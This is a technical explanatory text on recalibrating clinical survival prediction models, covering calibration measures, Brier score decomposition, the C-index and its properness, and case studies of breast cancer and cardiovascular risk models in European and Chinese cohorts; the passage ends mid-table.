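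The ratio can be 1 even when predictions are wrong, because errors can cancel out. For example, predictions of 5%, 20% and 41% average 22%, as do event frequencies of 10%, 20% and 36%. McLernon and colleagues therefore also check the calibration slope, which was 1.06 in the German cohort, and recommend plotting the whole curve. They describe an even stricter standard, under which predictions match event frequencies for every combination of covariates, and call it "utopic". Recalibration cannot reach that standard in general, because it gives patients with the same original risk the same new risk, even if their covariates differ.

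The integrated calibration index (ICI) is the average absolute gap between the predicted risk $p_i$ and the height of the smooth calibration curve at that prediction, $\hat c(p_i)$:

$$\text{ICI} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\hat c(p_i) - p_i\right|$$

If we take the three observed frequencies as the calibration curve, recalibration lowers the integrated calibration index (ICI) in the example from 16.3 percentage points to 0. In the German cohort, the ICI was 3.0 points without recalibration. The gap between predicted risk and the calibration curve was below 2.6 points for half of the patients and below 7.5 points for nine in ten.

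Some researchers report a test of calibration instead. *Effective Ways to Build and Evaluate Individual Survival Distributions* (2018) describes a version for censored data that compares the expected number of events in each group with the number implied by the Kaplan–Meier estimate. In the example, the test gives a p-value of about one in a billion. With 30 patients in the same proportions, it would give 0.13, although the predictions would be just as wrong. Because the p-value depends on the sample size as well as the size of the error, it is a poor measure of how much a recalibration has helped.

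### The Brier score and its censoring weights

The Brier score at time $t$ is the mean squared difference between each patient's predicted risk and the outcome, which is 1 if the patient had the event by $t$ and 0 otherwise. Patients censored before $t$ have no known outcome, so the standard estimate gives them a weight of zero and gives more weight to patients who stayed under observation. With the notation of the previous section, and $r_i$ as the predicted risk by time $t$, the formula in *Tabular Foundation Models Can Do Survival Analysis* (2026) becomes

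$$\text{BS}(t) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\frac{\delta_i\,\mathbb{1}[t_i \le t]}{\hat G(t_i)}\,(1-r_i)^2 + \frac{\mathbb{1}[t_i > t]}{\hat G(t)}\,r_i^2\right]$$

$\hat G$ is again the estimated probability of still being uncensored. At four and a half years, patients A and B have a weight of 1, C has a weight of 0, and D and E have a weight of 1.5. The weight C would have had is split equally between D and E, who were still in the study when C left. Uno's C-index squares these weights because both patients in a pair must remain uncensored, whereas the Brier score is calculated one patient at a time.

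The weights do not depend on the predicted risks, so recalibration changes only the squared errors. Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data*, warn about alternatives that calculate the weights from the predictions. In their experiments with such alternatives, a wrong forecast sometimes scored better than the true one. A comparison of a model before and after recalibration should use the same weights for both.

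The integrated Brier score averages the Brier score over a period of follow-up:

$$\text{IBS} = \frac{1}{t_2 - t_1}\int_{t_1}^{t_2}\text{BS}(t)\,dt$$

Evaluating a recalibrated model at more than one time can show whether the correction works at only one of them. The Kidney Failure Risk Equation, for example, needed a smaller correction at two years than at five, so applying the five-year factor to the two-year risks would make them slightly too low.

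A single $\hat G$ for the whole cohort is valid only if censoring is unrelated to the event time. A $\hat G$ that depends on covariates also allows for censoring that those covariates explain. Lillelund and colleagues simulated patients with known event times and made censoring depend increasingly on those times. A Cox model's true C-index fell from 0.634 under random censoring to 0.609 under the strongest dependence, while its true integrated Brier score rose from 0.090 to 0.245. The estimates from the censored data became more biased as the dependence grew, and could improve while the model got worse.

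Few methods address that problem. *Partial Identification of Survival Prediction Performance under Dependent Right Censoring* (2026) criticizes a recent Brier score for dependent censoring because it measures accuracy against imputed event times, which may differ from the true ones.

### Splitting the Brier score into three parts

The Brier score improves with recalibration even though it partly measures discrimination. To see why, suppose there is no censoring, and let $y_i$ be patient $i$'s outcome. Among the $n_k$ patients with predicted risk $p_k$, let $o_k$ be the share who have the event.

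Within a group, each error $p_k - y_i$ equals $(p_k - o_k) + (o_k - y_i)$. Squaring this produces a cross term, but it adds up to zero over the group because $o_k$ is the average of the outcomes. The average squared error is therefore

$$\frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i \in k}(p_k - y_i)^2 = (p_k - o_k)^2 + o_k(1 - o_k)$$

The last term is the variance of the outcomes within the group. Averaged over all groups, it equals the variance of the outcomes in the whole cohort minus the variance of the groups' event frequencies. With $\bar o$ as the overall event frequency, this gives

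$$\text{BS} = \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}(p_k - o_k)^2}_{\text{miscalibration}} \; - \; \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}(o_k - \bar o)^2}_{\text{resolution}} \; + \; \underbrace{\bar o(1 - \bar o)}_{\text{outcome variance}}$$

*Weighted Brier Score* (2024) credits the decomposition to Murphy, who published it in 1973. Resolution is higher when the model separates patients into groups with very different event frequencies. Resolution is subtracted because a lower Brier score is better.

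A strictly increasing recalibration never merges two groups. Each group keeps the same patients, so $n_k$, $o_k$ and $\bar o$ stay the same, and only the predicted risk $p_k$ can change. In the example, the first term before recalibration is (0.09² + 0.16² + 0.24²) / 3 = 0.0304. Setting each $p_k$ equal to $o_k$ reduces this term to zero.

| | Before recalibration | After recalibration |
|---|---|---|
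| Miscalibration | 0.0304 | 0 |
| Resolution | 0.0156 | 0.0156 |
| Outcome variance | 0.1789 | 0.1789 |
| Brier score | 0.1938 | 0.1633 |
| Concordance at ten years | 0.686 | 0.686 |

Resolution and concordance both stay the same here, but they are different quantities. A model that assigned risks of 40%, 20% and 10% to the low-, middle- and high-risk groups would still have a resolution of 0.0156, because it separates patients into the same groups. Its concordance would be 0.314, and its miscalibration would be 0.06. Recalibrating with an increasing function could not eliminate that miscalibration, because the event frequencies do not rise with the predicted risks.

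The formula needs several patients to share each predicted risk. If every patient had a unique prediction, each group would contain one person, and the "miscalibration" term would equal the entire Brier score. Researchers therefore group or smooth the predictions first, and the size of each term depends partly on how they do it. Dimitriadis and colleagues also use their isotonic curve for this step.

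*Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) proves that recalibration can reduce only the miscalibration term of the Brier score and of a wide class of other scores. In one of its examples, half of a population has a 90% risk and the other half a 10% risk, and a model predicts 50% for everyone. The model is perfectly calibrated, but its Brier score is 0.16 higher than it would be with the true risks. Recalibration cannot remove this difference, because any function of the prediction still gives everyone the same value. Separating the two halves requires different weights or new covariates.

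### Comparison with giving everyone the average risk

Predicting 23.3% for all 300 patients would give a Brier score of 0.1789, with no miscalibration and no resolution. The original model ranked patients better than this constant prediction but had a worse Brier score, 0.1938. After recalibration, its Brier score is better than that of the constant prediction.

Kattan and Gerds (2018), in *The index of prediction accuracy*, turn this comparison into a percentage:

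$$\text{IPA} = 1 - \frac{\text{BS}_{\text{model}}}{\text{BS}_{\text{null}}} = \frac{\text{resolution} - \text{miscalibration}}{\text{outcome variance}}$$

The index of prediction accuracy (IPA) compares a model's Brier score with that of a null model, which assigns every patient the Kaplan–Meier risk. The IPA is 100% for a perfect model and negative for a model that performs worse than the null model. In the example, recalibration raises the IPA from −8.3% to 8.7%. The comparison slightly disadvantages the original model, because the null model uses the average risk of the patients under study, which a doctor would not know in advance.

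Kattan and Gerds argue that the C-index cannot distinguish a useless model from a harmful one. Giving everyone the average risk, giving each patient a random number between 0 and 1, and predicting 0% or 100% by coin toss all give a C-index of about 0.5. For the 300 patients, the expected Brier scores would be 0.179, 0.333 and 0.5, respectively. The coin-toss model does the most damage if doctors act on it, because its predictions imply certainty.

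The Rotterdam model had an IPA of 15.5% in the data used to build it and 10.1% (confidence interval 2.9% to 16.0%) in the German cohort. Recalibration could do little about that fall, because calibration gaps as small as the German ones account for only one or two thousandths of a Brier score of 0.225. Most of the room for improvement was in resolution.

IPA values are hard to compare between populations because the outcome variance depends on how common the event is. The index is also an average, so it may barely change when predictions improve for only a few patients.

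### Proper scoring rules and the C-index

A scoring rule is proper if, on average, no prediction scores better than the true probability. It is strictly proper if every other prediction scores worse. The Brier score is strictly proper for a risk at a fixed time. If a patient's true risk is $q$ and the prediction is $p$, the expected score is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

This is lowest when $p = q$. *The Brier Score under Administrative Censoring* (2019) makes the same argument for predicted survival, where the expected Brier score is the mean squared distance between the predicted and true survival probabilities plus a constant that does not depend on the predictions. Jonkers and colleagues show that the censoring-weighted version remains proper if censoring is independent of the event time given the covariates and the weights use the correct censoring probabilities. Standard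 software for the integrated score does not always meet these conditions.

The C-index cannot be strictly proper, because halving every true risk leaves it unchanged. Blanche, Kattan and Gerds (2018) show in *The c-index is not proper for the evaluation of t-year predicted risks* that another prediction can even have a higher C-index than the true risk by time $t$, so the C-index is not proper either.

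In their counterexample, every patient has the same 63% risk of an event within one year, but a covariate affects when the events happen. At one extreme of the covariate, many events happen almost immediately, while at the other, nearly all happen close to the one-year mark. Predicting the true one-year risk for every patient gives a C-index of 50%. A Cox model based on the covariate wrongly gives patients different one-year risks, but it has a higher C-index, 61.9%, because it assigns higher risks to patients who are likely to have the event earlier.

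This cannot happen if the order of patients' true event rates never changes over time, as is the case when a Cox model is exactly right. Researchers can never fully confirm that from their data. For fixed-time risks, Blanche and colleagues recommend a time-dependent area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a patient who has the event by time $t$ had a higher predicted risk than a patient who is still event-free at $t$. In the counterexample, this AUC is 50% for both the Cox model and the true risk. They accept the C-index for studies of the order of events.

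The choice between the C-index and the AUC can matter in practice. Blanche and colleagues found that, among people with a liver disease, blood clotting time had an AUC close to 50% for eight-year outcomes, while the C-index still suggested some ability to discriminate. But the AUC is no better than the C-index for judging a recalibration. The concordance of 0.686 in the worked example is an AUC of this kind, and recalibration leaves it unchanged for the same reason it leaves the C-index unchanged. To detect the improvement, we need a measure that uses the size of the predicted risks, such as the Brier score or the ICI.

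### Why a recalibration can fail in another sample

Suppose a second hospital adopts the recalibrated model from the example, but 19%, 36% and 64% of its patients in the three groups have the event, as the original model predicted. The recalibrated risks of 10%, 20% and 40% are too low for these patients. Recalibration therefore raises the Brier score from 0.2049 to 0.2353, but the C-index again stays the same and doesn't reveal the error.

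The change in the Brier score depends on which set of predictions is closer to the event frequencies $o_k$ in the new sample:

$$\text{BS}_{\text{after}} - \text{BS}_{\text{before}} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\left[(p'_k - o_k)^2 - (p_k - o_k)^2\right]$$

Charpentier and Fernandes Machado derive the general version, in which a recalibrated model's excess error is the average distance between its predictions and the true event frequency at each original score. That distance can come from a difference between populations, or from chance if the first hospital had few events for estimating the correction.

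When researchers estimate a single factor for the baseline hazard from $d$ events, the standard error of its logarithm is about $1/\sqrt{d}$. For the risks in the worked example, this chance error adds roughly $0.045/d$ to the expected Brier score in new patients. With seven events, the increase would be 0.006, which is small compared with the 0.030 that recalibration removes. But if the original miscalibration added only 0.002 to the Brier score, recalibrating with fewer than about 22 events would make the score worse on average, even if a baseline shift could remove all of the miscalibration.

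More flexible methods usually need more data because they estimate more quantities from the same number of events. They also appear to perform best in the sample used to fit them, which is why Charpentier and Fernandes Machado recommend fitting the recalibration function on data not used to train the model. The benefit of recalibration then needs to be checked in patients who were not used for training or recalibration. For example, the isotonic staircase from the previous section lowers concordance in the 300 patients but still improves their Brier score from 0.1938 to 0.1651.

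## Recalibration tested in new patient cohorts

Two studies recalibrated survival models on new patients and reported both calibration and the C-index. One applied a breast cancer model to seven European cohorts, and the other applied three cardiovascular equations to almost 80,000 people in northern China.

### A breast cancer model in seven cohorts

Ensor and colleagues had data on 5,978 women treated for breast cancer at eight centres. They built a model on the 2,627 women from Rotterdam, then treated it as an existing model and tested it on the 3,351 women from the other seven centres, 1,019 of whom had a recurrence or died. The model's covariates are age, tumour size, number of affected lymph nodes, menopausal status and adjuvant treatment (further treatment after surgery, such as chemotherapy). Its weights differ from those of the Rotterdam model in the earlier examples.

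To measure calibration, they divided the average predicted survival by the Kaplan–Meier estimate. A ratio below 1 means that the model underestimates survival and so overestimates risk. Because most of the women remained free of recurrence, a ratio fairly close to 1 can correspond to a large error in risk. In the Swedish cohort, the ratio at six years was 0.73. *Evidence Synthesis for Prognosis and Prediction* (Ensor, 2017), a thesis containing an earlier version of the analysis, gives the difference between the two survival probabilities as 22 percentage points. These figures imply a predicted risk of about 40% and an observed risk of about 20%. In one of the two Danish cohorts, the model instead underestimated risk, predicting about 37% when the observed risk was about 48%.

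The researchers tried four updates in each cohort. Three were the recalibrations described earlier, and the fourth re-estimated the weight of one covariate, tumour size. The table gives the ratio averaged over the seven cohorts, with 95% prediction intervals in brackets. These intervals estimate where the ratio would fall in another, similar cohort. For the updated models, they apply only if researchers repeat the update with that cohort's own data.

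| Version of the model | Ratio at 1 year | Ratio at 3 years | Ratio at 6 years | C-index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.977 (0.908–1.052) | 0.934 (0.726–1.200) | 0.919 (0.598–1.414) | 0.667 |
| Baseline scaled by a constant | 0.990 (0.966–1.016) | 0.986 (0.967–1.005) | 1.005 (0.976–1.035) | 0.667 |
| Whole baseline re-estimated | 0.998 (0.989–1.007) | 0.997 (0.978–1.016) | 0.998 (0.969–1.027) | 0.667 |
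| Baseline scaled, slope applied | 0.990 (0.966–1.014) | 0.986 (0.967–1.005) | 1.006 (0.977–1.036) | 0.667 |
| Baseline scaled, tumour size re-weighted | 0.990 (0.966–1.015) | 0.985 (0.967–1.004) | 1.005 (0.976–1.034) | 0.667 |

The original model's average ratio of 0.919 at six years looks tolerable only because overestimates in some cohorts partly cancel underestimates in others. Its prediction interval is far too wide to use the model safely without changes. Scaling the baseline removed nearly all of the variation between cohorts and requires one new number for each.

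Re-estimating the whole baseline helped slightly more than scaling it because the cohorts also differed in when events happened. In Rotterdam the baseline hazard peaked about a year and a half after surgery and then fell steadily, while Ensor found lower and flatter baseline hazards elsewhere. Multiplying the Rotterdam curve by a constant lowers it but keeps the early peak, so the scaled model predicts slightly too much risk in the first years. The second row of the table shows this excess, which disappears by the sixth year. With a new baseline, the ratio is within 0.3% of 1 at all three times.

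Updating the slope was unlikely to do better in this comparison, because a ratio of averages cannot show whether predictions are too extreme in both directions, and the update kept the shape of the Rotterdam baseline. The update may also have had little to correct, since severe overfitting is unlikely with 1,224 events for eight weights. Ensor and colleagues also checked calibration plots across the range of risk and found that recalibration improved them substantially.

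They recommend scaling the baseline, the simplest update that brings nearly all the benefit. To support this, they estimated each version's probability of performing well in a new population, defined as having a C-index above 0.65 and a survival ratio between 0.95 and 1.05 at one year. The probability was 0.713 for the original model and close to 1 after any of the updates. These probabilities are hard to reconcile with the C-index's prediction interval of 0.56 to 0.76, which implies only about a two-in-three chance of exceeding 0.65, because meeting both conditions cannot be more likely than meeting one of them. The survival ratios are better evidence for the simple update.

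Re-weighting tumour size left the pooled C-index at 0.667, even though it can change the order of patients. The researchers chose this covariate because its effect varied notably between cohorts, but lymph nodes count for more in the prognostic index. A tumour of 20 to 50 mm adds 0.472, one to three affected nodes add 0.647, and four to ten add 1.260. If a cohort's own data raised the tumour weight to 0.70, a woman with a 30 mm tumour and no affected nodes would move above an otherwise similar woman with a 15 mm tumour and two affected nodes, but not above one with five. The pairs that swap places are mostly those whose predicted risks were already close. Either woman in such a pair may well have the event first, so the swaps put only slightly more pairs into the right order than into the wrong one.

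### Three cardiovascular equations in Kailuan

In *Validation and Recalibration of PCE, China-PAR, and PREVENT Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) followed 79,497 people aged 40 to 79 from the Kailuan community for up to ten years. None had cardiovascular disease at the start, and 80% were men. During follow-up, 3,988 men (6.2%) and 437 women (2.8%) had a heart attack or an ischaemic stroke (one caused by a blocked artery).

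The researchers tested the American Pooled Cohort Equations (PCE) of 2013, the Chinese China-PAR model of 2016 and the American Heart Association's PREVENT equations of 2023. Their measure of average calibration was 0.651 for PCE in men. This must be observed risk divided by predicted risk, although the methods text defines it the other way round. Under the definition in the text, the average prediction would be 0.651 times the observed risk, or about 4%. But the average was at least 5.8%, because a quarter of the men had predictions above 13.0%, half above 6.8% and three quarters above 3.5%. The corrected definition also fits the paper's conclusion that PCE overestimated risk.

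The paper reports that overestimate as 34.9%, which is the gap divided by the predicted risk. Divided by the observed risk, the gap is 54%. China-PAR's ratio of observed to predicted risk was 0.823 in men and 0.518 in women, so it predicted almost twice the observed risk for women. PREVENT underestimated risk in men, with a ratio of 1.294, and was close to correct in women, at 1.027.

Li and colleagues recalibrated each equation on a random 60% of the cohort and tested it on the other 31,557 people. For PCE and China-PAR, the first method replaced the baseline survival and the average covariate values with local ones, and the second also multiplied the prognostic index by a slope. PREVENT is a logistic model, so they re-estimated its intercept alone and then the intercept and slope together. They did all this separately for men and women and also reported the C-index within each sex, so using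 a different function for each sex cannot affect it.

The next table compares the two methods in the same 25,354 men and 6,203 women. In cells with two values, the first method's result comes first. The ICI, the average gap between predicted risk and the calibration curve, is in percentage points.

| Equation and sex | C-index, both methods | Calibration slope | ICI | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
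| PCE, men | 0.677 | 0.655 / 1.005 | 1.5 / 0.3 | 0.053 / 0.055 |
| PCE, women | 0.730 | 0.629 / 0.937 | 1.2 / 0.4 | 0.025 / 0.025 |
| China-PAR, men | 0.686 | 0.826 / 1.008 | 0.7 / 0.3 | 0.054 / 0.054 |
| China-PAR, women | 0.741 | 0.954 / 0.996 | 0.3 / 0.3 | 0.025 / 0.025 |
| PREVENT, men | 0.686 | 0.826 / 1.034 | 0.7 / 0.6 | 0.055 / 0.055 |
| PREVENT, women | 0.737 | 0.879 / 0.977 | 0.4 / 0.3 | 0.025 / 0.025 |

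Correcting the baseline with the first method made PCE's average prediction for men almost right, with an observed-to-predicted ratio of 0.977, but the predictions were still too spread out. The slope was 0.655, which means that a fourfold hazard ratio predicted between two men was nearer 2.5 in Kailuan. The second method brought the predictions closer together and cut the ICI by four fifths. The C-index was 0.677 (confidence interval 0.664 to 0.690) after either method. China-PAR already had a slope near 1 in women, so for them the second method improved little on the first.

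PREVENT still underestimated men's risk by about 6% after both methods. A likely reason is that ordinary logistic regression counts people who died or left before ten years as event-free, whereas the Kaplan–Meier estimate of observed risk does not. The Cox-based recalibration of the other two equations avoids this mismatch.

The Brier scores are puzzling because the score for PCE in men worsens from 0.053 to 0.055 while calibration improves. Only the miscalibration term can differ between the two methods, and it should fall. The index of prediction accuracy (IPA) suggests a mistake in the calculation. An IPA of 7.3% after the first method implies that giving every man the average risk would produce a Brier score of about 0.057. But at least 6.3% of these men had an event, so that score should be at least 0.059.

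The original equations show a similar oddity in the whole cohort. PCE in men and China-PAR in women, which overestimated risk most, had the highest IPAs (16.4% and 14.2%), and PREVENT in men, which underestimated it most, had the lowest (1.7%). Overestimation would not improve a proper score, so these Brier scores are poor evidence against correcting the slope. Even a correct calculation would show little difference, because gaps of one or two percentage points between predicted and observed risk add only a few ten-thousandths to the score.

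The study's main results for the original equations cover the whole cohort, so they aren't directly comparable with the results after recalibration. PCE's C-index in women is 0.735 in those main results and 0.730 in the table above because the two values come from different groups of women. The study's calibration plots show the original and recalibrated equations in the same people. Recalibration brought most predictions closer to the observed risks, although some errors remained in the highest-risk groups.

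### Whether a correction holds for other patients

A new cohort can show how far a model's predictions are off and whether the baseline, the slope or both need correcting. It gives less information about how well the corrected model will perform elsewhere.

Ensor and colleagues estimated and tested each update in the same patients. Re-estimating the baseline makes the average prediction match the cohort almost automatically, so ratios near 1 are weak evidence that the predictions will fit the next patients at that centre. The Nijmegen cohort had only 80 events, so the constant that scales the baseline hazard has a standard error of about 11%. An error twice that size would turn a true risk of 30% into an estimate of 25% or 36%.

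Li and colleagues tested their corrections on people whose data had not been used to make them, and with 2,388 events among the men used for recalibration, chance errors were small. But because the split was random, both groups shared the same community, doctors and years of follow-up. Nieboer, van der Ploeg and Steyerberg (2016), in *Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models*, distinguish reproducibility, which is valid prediction in a very similar population, from transportability to a related but different one, and the Kailuan study tests only the reproducibility of the recalibration.

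Results elsewhere in China suggest that the Kailuan correction would not work well in other populations. China-PAR overestimated women's risk in Kailuan, but Li and colleagues cite a study of 226,406 people in Yinzhou, in the southeast, in which it underestimated women's five-year risk by 40%. Applying the Kailuan correction there would lower predictions that are already too low. Li and colleagues also cite a study of 11,169 adults in the rural north in which PCE underestimated men's risk by 76%, and by more than 80% after recalibration. Estimating the baseline from those adults would have made the average prediction match their average risk, so the recalibration presumably used data from other people.

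Calibration also varied widely between four US health systems when researchers tested PREVENT on the records of 270,320 patients, according to the American College of Cardiology's *How Well Does the PREVENT Model Predict 10-Year ASCVD Risk* (2025). A single national correction would not fit all four systems equally well.

Recalibration also carries any errors in a cohort's records into the predictions. Li and colleagues counted only heart attacks and ischaemic strokes, and acknowledge that they may have missed some. If so, the recalibrated risks are too low, even though they match the recorded events.

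Recalibration can also misstate untreated risk when patients take statins during follow-up. Doctors use PCE and PREVENT to estimate this untreated risk when discussing whether to start a statin. *PREVENT and PCE Models for Estimating ASCVD Risk Stratified by Statin Exposure* (2025) points out that the development of these equations did not fully account for statins taken during follow-up. If statins prevent some events in a cohort, recalibrating to the remaining events gives the risk under the treatment the cohort received. In Kailuan, only 0.8% of participants took lipid-lowering drugs at the start, so the size of this effect depends on how many began later.

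Ensor and colleagues note that a recalibrated model is, strictly speaking, a new model that also needs validation, and that this cycle of recalibration and validation could continue indefinitely. They consider further validation elsewhere less important if a practice tailors a model to its own patients and uses it only on them.

### Why one model's C-index ranged from 0.61 to 0.73

The breast cancer model's C-index varied much more between the seven cohorts than it did with any update. Ensor and colleagues think differences in patient mix are the most likely reason. A simulation by Nieboer and colleagues shows how patient mix can change the C-index. They kept the effect of a single covariate the same but made the new patients more alike by reducing the covariate's standard deviation by a quarter. The C-index for binary outcomes fell from 0.92 to 0.88, although the covariate's weight was still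 correct.

The published patient numbers allow a rough check of this explanation. The third column below is the standard deviation of the lymph-node part of the prognostic index, calculated from the model's weights and the share of women in each node category. The fourth column also includes adjuvant treatment, which lowers a woman's index by 0.454. This calculation assumes that each centre treated women with affected nodes first.

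| Cohort | C-index (95% interval) | Spread from nodes | Spread from nodes and treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark 1 | 0.61 (0.57–0.65) | 0.45 | 0.28 |
| Lille | 0.64 (0.59–0.69) | 0.49 | 0.40 |
| St Cloud | 0.65 (0.60–0.70) | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| Nijmegen | 0.66 (0.59–0.72) | 0.53 | 0.37 |
| Denmark 2 | 0.67 (0.62–0.71) | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| Switzerland | 0.72 (0.67–0.76) | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Sweden | 0.73 (0.68–0.77) | 0.52 | 0.43 |

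Denmark 1 has the narrowest spread and the lowest C-index. Two thirds of its patients had no affected nodes and fewer than 1% had more than ten, so the model had little to separate them by. Nodes alone do not explain the high values in Switzerland and Sweden, but treatment may help to. If only women with affected nodes receive treatment, it offsets part of their extra risk. In Switzerland and Sweden almost 80% of women had adjuvant treatment, so many without affected nodes must have had it too.

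Patient mix probably does not account for the whole range. *Heterogeneity in coronary heart disease risk* uses an approximate formula for yes-or-no outcomes and normally distributed covariates:

$$C \approx \Phi\left(\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the prognostic index and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. By this formula, a rise from 0.61 to 0.73 requires $\sigma$ to more than double, from 0.40 to 0.87, but the last column of the table rises by only a little over 50% between Denmark 1 and Sweden. Chance may explain some of the rest, and the weights may suit the Swedish patients better.

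Calibration also suggests that the cohorts differed in more than their mix of covariates. According to *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (van Amsterdam, 2024), a change in patient mix should affect a prognostic model's discrimination but leave a well-calibrated model well calibrated, provided that patients with the same covariates have the same risk everywhere. Calibration did change in the breast cancer cohorts, so women with the same covariates must have had different risks in different places, which fits the differences in baseline hazard.

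For diagnostic models, which infer a present disease from its effects, van Amsterdam predicts the opposite, with stable discrimination and unstable calibration. The evidence so far is limited. In 1,170 validations of cardiovascular models, the variance of the relative change in discrimination was about eight times as large for prognostic models as for diagnostic ones, but only 16 of the validations concerned diagnostic models. The data included no calibration figures, so the prediction about calibration could not be tested. Van Calster and colleagues describe a study in which all the diagnostic models for ovarian cancer discriminated better at specialist cancer centres than at other hospitals, which does not fit easily with the prediction of stable discrimination.

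Nieboer and colleagues used two benchmarks to separate the effect of patient mix on the C-index from that of unsuitable weights. The first is the C-index the model would have in the new patients if its predictions were exactly right, which they calculated by simulating outcomes from the predicted risks. The second is the C-index after re-estimating all the weights in the new patients. They applied both to a model that predicts death within six months of a brain injury. The model's C-index ranged from 0.64 to 0.85 across 14 cohorts. In one cohort, it fell from the original 0.71 to 0.68. The first benchmark there was 0.69, so the fall came mainly from a narrower patient mix. Unsuitable weights had a substantial effect in at least eight other cohorts.

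An unchanged C-index can hide such a problem. In another of their simulations, the new patients were more varied but the covariate had a weaker effect. The C-index remained at 0.92, but would have been 0.96 if the original weight had still been correct. With only one covariate, re-estimating the weight cannot improve the ranking. The original predictions are too extreme for these patients, and a slope of about two thirds would correct them.

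## Updates called recalibration that do change the concordance index

Some studies report that recalibration raised the C-index, in one case by 0.075. In each case, the researchers applied different functions to different patients or refitted the weights, so these results do not contradict the proof. The C-index can also change because of how a program turns a survival curve into a ranking.

### The WHO model in ten Chinese regions

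The World Health Organization (WHO) publishes a cardiovascular risk model that needs no blood test. It uses age, smoking, systolic blood pressure and body mass index, with separate equations for men and women. In *WHO cardiovascular disease risk prediction model performance in 10 regions, China*, Yang, Ding and colleagues (2023) applied the model to 412,225 people aged 40 to 79. Before recalibration, the number of cases it predicted was 19% of the number that occurred in women and 54% in men. Recalibrating the model separately in each region raised these figures to 103% and 109%.

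| C-index | Women, before | Women, after | Men, before | Men, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten regions together | 0.674 | 0.749 | 0.698 | 0.753 |
| Average within regions | 0.690 | 0.690 | 0.706 | 0.711 |

The C-index rose substantially across the whole population but barely changed within regions. The recalibrated model uses where each person lives, which the original model did not.

Suppose the original model gives a patient in region A a risk of 20% and a patient in region B a risk of 15%. The model is right in A, but the event rate in B is twice the predicted rate. Doubling the cumulative hazard in B raises that patient's risk to 1 − 0.85² = 27.75%, which is now higher than the risk of the patient in A. Another patient in B, whose risk was 10%, moves up to 19% and still ranks below the B patient at 27.75%.

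The first two patients switch order if the factor for region B is above 1.37, the ratio of their original cumulative hazards (0.223 and 0.163). If the new risks are right, the patient in B will have the event first in 59% of comparable pairs like this one, so recalibration raises the share of such pairs ranked correctly from 41% to 59%.

In a Cox model, multiplying the baseline hazard in region $r$ by a factor $k_r$ is the same as adding a constant to the prognostic index of everyone who lives there:

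$$h(t) = k_r\,h_0(t)\,\exp(\text{PI}) = h_0(t)\,\exp(\text{PI} + \ln k_r)$$

The constant $\ln k_r$ is the weight of a new covariate, "lives in region $r$". For region B it is ln 2 = 0.693. Yang and colleagues say that recalibrating by region is equivalent to adding region as a predictor. In the terms used here, this update is recalibration within each region and extension across the country.

Region is a strong predictor in these data. The ten-year risk of stroke was over 30% in Nangang and under 10% in Wuzhong. If two regions had 100 people each, and 30 people had a stroke in one and 10 in the other, a model that gave everyone their region's average risk would have a concordance of 0.656, even though it could not rank people within a region. Pairing the 40 people who had a stroke with the 160 who did not would give 6,400 pairs. The model would order 2,700 correctly and 700 incorrectly,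 and the other 3,000, in which both people live in the same region, would be ties that count as half.

If the ten regions were equal in size, about nine in ten comparable pairs would consist of people from different regions, and the women's figures would imply that concordance among these pairs rose from about 0.67 to about 0.76. The same effect explains why discrimination improved among older people and people with hypertension or diabetes, since each of these groups includes people from all ten regions.

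Yang and colleagues also tried the WHO's recalibration parameters for East Asia, using the versions for several different years. These parameters are the same for all ten regions, and discrimination barely changed.

A second model from the same Chinese cohort shows that the gain depends on how accurately the recalibration captures regional differences. In *Development of a Model to Predict 10-Year Risk*, Yang, Han and colleagues (2022) recalibrated the model in two ways. One used only each region's disease rates and average risk factors by age and sex, which health authorities might realistically have. The other used the ten-year risks observed in the cohort itself. The overall C-index in women rose from 0.734 to 0.754 with the first method and to 0.774 with the second. Within regions, it stayed almost the same with both.

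### Which C-index to report

van Klaveren, Steyerberg and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing discriminative ability of risk models in clustered data*, separate concordance within clusters, such as hospitals or regions, from concordance between them. They consider the first more relevant when doctors choose whom to treat within one centre. A doctor in Wuzhong compares patients who all live in Wuzhong, so the rise from 0.674 to 0.749 does not help with that comparison. It would help a national programme that had to decide which people across China to invite first.

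Hospitals can have the same effect as regions. *Prediction models for clustered data* (Bouwmeester, Twisk and colleagues, 2013) reports a simulation in which the overall C-index was 0.79 for a standard model and 0.82 when the predictions included each centre's own effect.

The average within clusters also depends on how researchers weight the clusters. For a model of death after brain injury, van Klaveren and colleagues obtained averages from 0.75 to 0.84 across the same 35 European centres, depending on the weights. In the Chinese study, a simple average of the ten regional values for women is 0.709 instead of the published 0.690. This simple average is the same before and after recalibration, so the choice of weights does not affect the conclusion.

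In *World Health Organization cardiovascular disease risk charts*, Kaptoge, Pennells and colleagues (2019) developed the WHO models and recalibrated them for 21 regions of the world. In the version that includes cholesterol, 60-year-old male smokers with the same risk factors have an estimated ten-year risk of 11% in Andean Latin America and 30% in central Asia. If people from both regions were pooled, recalibration could change the C-index. Kaptoge and colleagues instead calculated it separately in each study and averaged the results by country, which leaves out comparisons between people in different countries.

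### Why the C-index still moved slightly within regions

Within a region, the C-index changed by at most 0.001 in women. In men, it rose in all ten regions, by 0.002 to 0.007. If recalibration had applied the same increasing function to every man's total risk, the C-index in men would not have changed.

The WHO model consists of two Cox models, one for coronary heart disease and one for stroke. Kaptoge and colleagues kept them apart so that each could have its own regional recalibration, because the balance between heart attacks and strokes varies around the world. The total risk comes from combining the two results:

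$$\text{total risk} = 1 - (1 - \text{coronary risk}) \times (1 - \text{stroke risk})$$

Recalibration keeps patients in the same order of risk for each disease, but it can change the order of their total risks because the two models have different weights. The next table applies the published weights for men to two 60-year-olds with a body mass index of 25. It then covers the case where the stroke hazard in their region is four times the predicted hazard and the coronary hazard is as predicted.

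| Man | Coronary risk | Stroke risk | Total risk | Recalibrated stroke risk | Recalibrated total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
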